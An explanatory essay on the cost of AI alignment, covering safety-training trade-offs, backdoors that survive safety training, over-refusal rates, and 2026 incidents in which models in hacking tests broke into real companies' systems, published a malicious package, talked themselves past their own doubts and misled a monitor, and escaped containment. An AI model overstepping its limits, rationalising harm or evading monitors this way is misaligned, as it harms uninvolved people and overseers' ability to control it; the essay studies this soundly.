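
The earliest measurements used a very light form of alignment. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Anthropic began each prompt to a model with a 4,600-word text of fourteen invented conversations, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

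On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the conversations than without them, presumably because the extra text interfered with the task. The two largest models did better with them. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the conversations. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance. None of their fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful.

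OpenAI went much further with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to maximize a reward based on the second model's predictions.

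This training made the model worse at answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible continuation of a text, and translating French into English. To limit the damage, the researchers mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight of these examples for every training episode with the reward. The model then beat GPT-3 at choosing continuations but still did somewhat worse on translation and two reading tests.

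Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little additional computing power. GPT-3's pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Learning from the contractors' examples took 4.9 and the final stage took 60, which together is about 1.8% of the pre-training. That excludes the pay of the contractors and researchers. Leike roughly guessed that all of InstructGPT's development costs came to 5–20% of GPT-3's.

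The contractors also preferred the aligned model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an aligned model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks that called for using only the information provided, the aligned models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For customers who wanted a model to do what they asked, alignment improved performance, because a model that only predicts text is hard to use. This supports LeCun's idea that safety can be part of making the product work.

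However, GPT-3 is not the right comparison for a race between companies, because even a careless rival would train its model to follow instructions. Training a model to follow instructions also doesn't necessarily make it harmless. When the researchers asked InstructGPT for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Delay is harder to judge than computing power. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that reusing the data and code later cut this to three. Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 50% more time concerns this kind of delay. Nine months would add 50% to the development time of a model that had taken eighteen months, and three months would add 50% if it had taken six. Leike warned against expecting the delay to keep shrinking, because more capable models will eventually need new methods, particularly when they do work that people struggle to evaluate.

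### Reasoning models

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length in writing before answering, and safety training could now interfere with that reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. They tried two sets of a thousand examples, one in which the same brief thought came before every refusal and one in which the model reasoned at length before refusing.

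| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, so it added little to the work of developing the model. But training on brief refusals nearly halved the model's accuracy, leaving it worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Another model, LIMO32B, became less accurate without becoming safer when trained on reasoned refusals. Its accuracy on a science test fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while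 its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They trained the models only on harmful questions, whereas the InstructGPT team had mixed in ordinary problems to protect other abilities. A thousand examples with the same short thought may well have taught the models to stop thinking. The measure of harm was also broad, and one of their examples of a harmful question asks for "the f word" in Spanish.

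Later researchers have tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must reduce the other.

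### A mathematical definition

Most researchers have measured the tax by subtracting one test score from another. Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, proposed a definition that might predict the loss of capability before training begins (*What Is the Alignment Tax?*, 2026). A model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. He asks how far training can move the point towards safety without the model losing capability.

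Let v be an arrow of length one in the safety direction, and let C be the space spanned by all the capability directions. The part of v that lies in C is its projection, P_C v. The tax rate is the square of that projection's length:

τ = ‖P_C v‖².

If safety is at right angles to every capability, τ is 0 and improving safety costs nothing. If safety lies entirely within C, τ is 1 and any change in safety also changes some capability. Developers limit how far training may move the model from its starting point. If B is that limit, the most safety they can gain without changing any capability is

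B√(1 − τ).

Suppose there are two dimensions and one capability. Let the safety direction be (1, 0) and the capability direction (−0.6, 0.8), so that the two partly conflict. The projection of the safety direction onto the capability direction has length 0.6, so τ = 0.36. Let the limit B be 10. If the developers move the model straight towards safety, to (10, 0), they gain 10 units of safety and lose 6 of capability. If they move it to (8, 6) instead, they gain 8 units of safety, and capability changes by −0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 0. The formula also gives 10 × √0.64 = 8 units of safety.

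| Capability given up | Most safety the developers can gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 10.0 |

Four-fifths of the possible safety can be achieved without losing any capability, but each further gain requires a larger loss than the one before. At a tax rate of 0.99, only a tenth could be achieved without any loss.

The tax rate τ alone doesn't show whether alignment will make a model worse, because τ is a square and is the same whether safety and capability conflict or support each other. If the capability direction were (0.6, 0.8), τ would still be 0.36, but moving straight towards safety would raise capability by 6 units. Young recognises this case as a negative tax. Developers therefore also need to check whether the angle between the two directions is more than 90 degrees, which would mean that they conflict.

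Young also divides the tax into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. A small model has to represent many unrelated features in few dimensions, so some of them overlap by accident. This overlap shrinks as the model gets more dimensions, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast. But some useful abilities may inherently overlap with dangerous ones. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require understanding what readers believe and feel, and knowledge of chemistry helps with both medicines and poisons. Researchers could test the theory by measuring τ in models of several sizes and checking which overlaps shrink.

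Young reports no such test, and says the theory's agreement with earlier experiments is not evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. The theory also concerns small changes and average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that has to withstand deliberate attacks. Most importantly, the theory takes the safety direction, v, as given. If v represents "refuses requests that sound dangerous" rather than "does what its developers intend", the formula gives the tax for refusing those requests.

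### A low tax in late 2026, and where the cost went

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar geometry during training. At each step it calculates which change would make the model safer and which would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. It trains on mathematics, programming and other general problems at the same time.

The average score of a model with 14 billion parameters on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. Its share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, rose from 56% to 100%. Within the average, its general knowledge score fell by three points, and its gain on a mathematics competition came from one extra problem out of thirty. Still, performance suffered far less than in Huang and colleagues' study.

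Sun and colleagues also tested how often a model with 7 billion parameters refused harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones. Safety training raised the refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7%, while general performance barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. Adding training on such harmless requests reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but average safety fell from 99% to 96%. Refusing reasonable questions makes a model less useful to customers, but tests of mathematics and coding don't measure that loss.

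A developer planning larger models also needs to know whether the cost will grow faster than the model does. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats each risk separately and writes the effort needed to bring it down to a fixed level as

effort = a × N^α,

where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale reanalysed public data on small models that classify texts, for example as spam, and found that the computing power needed to make them resist attacks grew with an exponent of 0.60. A model ten times larger needs about four times as much, so the effort fell from about 0.3% of pre-training for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

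In a second experiment, on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly depended on model size, with an exponent of −0.05. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the exponent was 0.89, but the measurement was too uncertain to show whether the true value was below 1. For some risks, the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models. Canale does not extend the findings to the most capable models now in use. The findings suggest that the effort alignment takes varies by risk, so a developer could keep up with one risk while falling behind on another.

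### When training removes the evidence

All these figures depend on tests that can detect whether a model has improved. Suppose engineers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may keep taking them without mentioning them. A count of the mentioned shortcuts would show the same improvement either way. Engineers at the imaginary company DeepAI faced this danger when they were tempted to remove each symptom their detectors found.

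Canale cites an experiment with a similar result. Researchers gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. They found that training a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave could teach it to hide the trigger.

Sun and colleagues' method does train the written reasoning, rewarding a model when its reasoning identifies harmful requests and contains nothing malicious. This reward accounts for part of the method's good safety scores. They include it because harmful details can appear in the reasoning even when the final answer is a refusal. Their results don't show that the models learned to hide anything, but a developer who used the method would still need another way to check that clean reasoning reflected what the model was doing.

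Canale distinguishes between the results of a developer's usual tests, the results of an extra audit, and the true state of the model, which nobody observes directly. In an invented example, developers have corrected 15 faults, but their tests have missed two more. Judging by those tests, they have corrected 100% of the faults, but the true figure is 15 out of 17, or 88%. An audit with an 80% chance of finding each hidden fault would put the figure at about 90% on average. If the audit raised no false alarms, its figure could never be lower than the true one.

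Even a company that studies its own models closely may struggle to show that they are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of the report's three subjects. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Its previous rating was very low, which it said the evidence could still plausibly support.

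Such a risk can be low because a model behaves well or because it can't do much damage. A low rating that depends on limited abilities will stop being reassuring as models become more capable, which is the goal of Anthropic and its competitors. A company would then need better assurance, and the tax on today's models is a poor guide to how large the tax will be for that.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

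Developers hope that AI systems will do much of this work. Leike pointed out that these systems could be quite inefficient and still be worth using, because they would not be competing for customers. Suppose that the computing power for alignment research would normally come to 1% of the cost of developing a new model. If aligned AI researchers needed eleven times as much computing power as unaligned ones, a tax of 1,000%, the research would still come to only 11% of that cost. Delay would matter more than inefficiency, because somebody would have to slow the development of new models if alignment research fell behind.

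That arithmetic assumes that each new generation of models needs about the same amount of alignment work and has a similar alignment tax. If the tax rose sharply with each generation, the increases would compound.

Leike also considered the possibility that researchers might find a method that keeps working however capable models become. Developers would have to pay for that discovery only once, so he thought even a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be acceptable, provided somebody could raise the money in time.

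The experts don't always agree with one another, so the test may understate what the models can do. But for now, AI seems likely to reduce the effort of fixing faults that people can already measure faster than the effort of deciding what else to look for. A company could then report many more fixes without knowing much more about whether its model is safe.

### Does a low tax refute the strong claim?

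For the behaviour that developers have measured, training models to behave safely has required little extra computing power, which counts against the strong version of the claim, that making a system safe is much harder than making it work. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which produced InstructGPT, took under 2% of the computing power used in pre-training. Sun and colleagues made models refuse far more harmful requests with little loss on general tests. Neither result required anywhere near 50% more computing power. The extra time needed is less certain, because OpenAI spent nine months on InstructGPT.

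But alignment also means pursuing the developers' intentions in situations they did not test, and there are signs that current training does not achieve this. EvalSafetyGap describes a hypothesis that some alignment training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds support for this in particular models, but not enough to generalize. Canale cites one experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another in which safety training often changed only the first few words of a model's answers. Such training may have needed few resources because it changed so little.

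Nobody has measured the alignment tax for the more demanding kind of alignment, because that would require a way to tell when a model has it. Canale came closest, by deliberately planting a backdoor in models of five sizes. Safety training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor with between 128 and 256 examples, but after general safety training that did not use the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five sizes.

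A planted backdoor may differ from a fault that arises by itself, and Canale warns that planted faults may be easier to find. Even so, the backdoor was much harder to remove without knowing its trigger. A developer who sincerely wanted to remove it, but did not know the trigger, would probably have paid for the safety training and released the model with the backdoor still in it.

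## Anthropic's 2026 security tests that reached real systems

A developer can measure how much damage a model could do even if it can't find every fault in the model. Anthropic tests how well a model can break into computers before releasing it, and uses the results to design safeguards. The company began in February 2025 with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges. In each one, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag.

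Anthropic's released models run with classifiers, programs that watch a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. Testers switch these off because they would block the skills under test, but the model keeps its safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the aim is to measure what the underlying model can do, which is safe only if nothing can get out of the test environment. In 2026 the company found four incidents in which something had gotten out.

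### Four break-ins

An outside company, Irregular, had built all four test environments. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

The first incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As Muncaster reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), the model accidentally made its target unreachable. It then tried to abort the task, but another fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It eventually entered a machine belonging to an outside organisation, collected passwords and read one person's personal information.

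Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

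Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

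This caused far less harm than Cutter's vaccine or the 737 MAX, but the harm also fell on people who had no part in deciding to run the test. Two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In its first search of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into a real system, about one in 23,500. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample would have had about a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of missing all six. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, reviewers would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs, and they would still have had to recognise the break-in.

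The search also missed a set of transcripts, including the one from the January incident. Anthropic found that incident in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from training or tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed these, identified the same four incidents and found no others of similar severity.

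One person working full-time would need about 770 years to review the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each. Checking this many transcripts therefore depends on AI, which can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. It flagged about half when the model's written reasoning was removed. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that it would catch kinds of break-ins nobody has seen yet.

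Preventing the incidents would have taken much less work than finding them. Somebody could have checked before each test that the machines had no internet connection. Anthropic wanted its tests to be safe and could easily have done this check, but it didn't know that its partner's environment needed one.

### Two faults in the models

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had been misled about where they were. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped by itself.

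By 9 September Anthropic still blamed the misconfiguration, but it had also come to blame two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

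The new diagnosis rested partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers restarted the research model, it usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

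Yann LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes is partly right, since Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that better containment would not have fixed the models' faults.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test, with no permitted way to solve it, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. They did this only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The results therefore can't show how often the models would do the same on the real internet.

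### The more usable version

Anthropic had also made a choice about Mythos 5 that probably made it worse. It trained two versions of the model. The first practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second was trained without these tasks, because Anthropic was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

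But in later experiments, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, while a version trained from the same midpoint with a broader set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and doubts that the tasks were the main cause of the laziness. In Jan Leike's terms, Anthropic gave up some alignment to avoid a performance tax that may have been close to zero.

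This failure is more ordinary than deliberate corner-cutting. Every employee who tried the model could see the harm to usability, while the benefit to alignment was too small for the available tests to distinguish from chance. A company that cares about both will tend to favour the one it can see, especially if its customers can switch to a rival's model. Anthropic says it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, but to keep that promise it will need tests that can detect the benefit.

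### What the company had already spent, and what it changed

Anthropic had put much work into safety before the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws, such as ways to earn a reward by cheating. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and put those back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

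Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the ordinary models did nothing as severe. This shows that such training can produce reckless behaviour, though the company has not found a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

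Despite that effort, the company had neglected its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. After the incidents it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners must now verify that the test environment is isolated before every test and check that each challenge has a solution. Prompts must state what is off limits as an instruction ("you should not access the internet") rather than as a claim that might be false.

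These rules resemble the vaccine standards of May 1955. Most of the rules cost little, but continuous monitoring costs more, and OpenAI has published an estimate of its cost.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the new security standards, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This overhead falls mostly on research, so it is less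 likely to drive customers to a rival than the product taxes Leike worried about.

A separate event followed on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI had a safety case for this training, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

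The first assumption was wrong, and the second was correct but not enough. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

At first OpenAI stopped only that run. By 27 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.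 OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack the containment, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new routes to the internet among their findings.

A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says output also stops if the system goes down. Such a system would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but it would not have shortened the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged the alert. If a model can do serious damage in a few minutes, safety would still depend on the automatic stop.

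OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one. It intended the wider pause to last only until it had confirmed that the known gap was closed and had tested the system for others. Proving that no gaps remained would take much longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It described the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a goal.

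### Why the companies looked, and why they told

Anthropic had the January transcript for about seven months before it found the break-in. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and had found three incidents by the next day. If the search took so little time, Anthropic could have run it in the spring, but it apparently had no reason to suspect a problem until OpenAI disclosed one.

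Good intentions better explain what the company did next. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, and the following Monday it told the affected organisations it could reach. Those organisations hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet. Instead it went public within a week and got headlines such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

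Self-interest could have led to the same decision. After OpenAI's disclosure, journalists and officials were likely to ask other labs whether their models had done anything similar, and a break-in that emerged later would have looked much worse. The account of the two versions of Mythos 5 is stronger evidence of sincerity, because few people outside the company could have known about that choice. But Anthropic had by then agreed to let METR question its employees, so it might have come out anyway.

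Outside scrutiny improved the search, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR. Muncaster points out that Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day after the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute. The report may have sped up the talks with METR, but it can't have prompted them, because Anthropic had mentioned them in July.

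OpenAI was under more pressure. In early September, outside researchers reported that AI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a little-known German wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. TechSpot also mentions a Senate investigation and a June breach of an Australian government website that the authorities heard about only in September. Someone at OpenAI had stopped the affected run on 20 September, before any of its details were public. OpenAI decided on the wider pause separately and announced it while already facing questions about several other incidents.

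Rivalry can also make a company too confident in public. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training. Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Both wanted the whole industry to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited such incidents when he called for an industry-wide slowdown.

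Outsiders could still see only what the companies let them see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR expected different terms in future, but a company with more to hide could have used the same contract to suppress the findings.

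## Races in theory and in the laboratory

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the whole AI industry to slow down in 2026, yet neither stopped by itself. Nobody can rerun that year with fewer or friendlier rivals to see what would change. Game theorists study such questions with simplified races in which they can change one motive at a time. Two researchers have also had several hundred people play such a race for money.

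### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

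A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its two options are worth:

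- just under s − Δ, if it undercuts the leader and wins;
- (1 − e)s, if it lets the leader win.

Undercutting pays when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to

s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore settles at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses complete safety, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, while losing is worth 0.5. The leader then has to give up a little safety to get back in front, and the laggard responds in the same way. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4, because undercutting and losing are then both worth 0.2 to the laggard. The risk of disaster is then 60%.

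With the same lead, other levels of enmity give very different risks:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

These are the highest safety levels the leader can keep. If the laggard has cut its precautions more than is useful to it, the leader has to drop below these levels to stay ahead.

### Goodwill towards whom?

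In every row of the table, both teams would rather succeed safely than cause a disaster, and both could choose complete safety. The risk is 80% in one row and zero in another entirely because of how the teams feel about losing to each other, not because of whether they want a safe outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the laggard's. A leader with no ill will toward its rival would still end up at a safety level of Δ/e if it tried to stay ahead, because e would be the rival's enmity.

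A company may also have high enmity without malice, because it sincerely believes that its competitor would misuse a powerful AI or that nobody else takes the danger seriously. In the model, that belief has the same effect as hatred. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate model of rival states, also finds that hostility matters. A moderately adversarial state that is behind in a risky technology holds off on using the technology unless it catches up.

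An agreement could partly substitute for goodwill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that whoever wins will give a fixed share of the profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. If the teams value the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 80% reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.2, which is enough for complete safety with a lead of 0.2. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the pledge has to be about 87%. The losers also have to trust the winner to pay, and a company with an extremely powerful AI might be able to ignore its contracts.

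### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. With µ = 2, the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these risks of disaster:

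| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams nearly always make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

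More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions, while a team without this information has to choose a level of caution that makes sense on average.

Whether openness makes a race more dangerous depends on the model, which matters to anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They conclude that the race is usually less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. One reason is that states may learn that they are far apart, and then compete less.

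*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each team knows how safe its own AI is, though Armstrong and colleagues mention that a fuller model could include uncertainty about safety levels. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 knows, without spending anything to find out, that it is running a 60% risk. Real developers have to pay for assurance and may still be wrong. If the precautions worked only half as well as the team believed, the true risk would be 80%. The model therefore leaves out one of the main costs of safety, and a rival could save money by skipping assurance as well as precautions.

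### When careless development spreads

Companies may copy competitors that do well rather than calculate like the teams in that model. Han, Pereira and colleagues studied this possibility in *To regulate or not* (2019) using evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread through a population. In their model, 100 developers race in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random.

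A developer without precautions works s times as fast (s is now a speed, not a safety level). It also runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, write out the average earnings per round. With s = 1.5 and a prize so large that other income hardly matters, the earnings are as follows, counting what a safe developer earns against another safe one as 1:

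| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Earnings if p = 10% | Earnings if p = 60% | Earnings if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.35 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

When the risk is 60%, a developer earns 1 if everyone is safe and 0.6 if nobody is. But a careless developer whose rival is careful earns 1.2, so others copy the careless developer until carelessness is the norm and everyone is worse off.

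Safety is better for the developers as a group when 1 > s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s. It spreads unaided only if it earns more on average than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires 1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of s = 1.5, the thresholds for p are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would gain from safety but drift away from it.

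No developer in this population is hostile, and their intentions don't affect the outcome. A developer that cared deeply about safety would still lose to a careless rival, and others would copy the winner. Starting safely and then copying the rival doesn't help in a short race, presumably because a careless rival is ahead after the first round.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies do much better. Uneven competition also favors safety. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Carelessness spread much less in these networks than in networks where every developer had the same number of rivals.

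Below the first threshold, racing without precautions is the better choice in the model, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm there. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to people like the children who received Cutter's vaccine. If a setback also hurts people outside the race, caution makes sense at lower risks than the model implies. Related models cover rewards, penalties and, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the price of computing power.

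### A race between strangers

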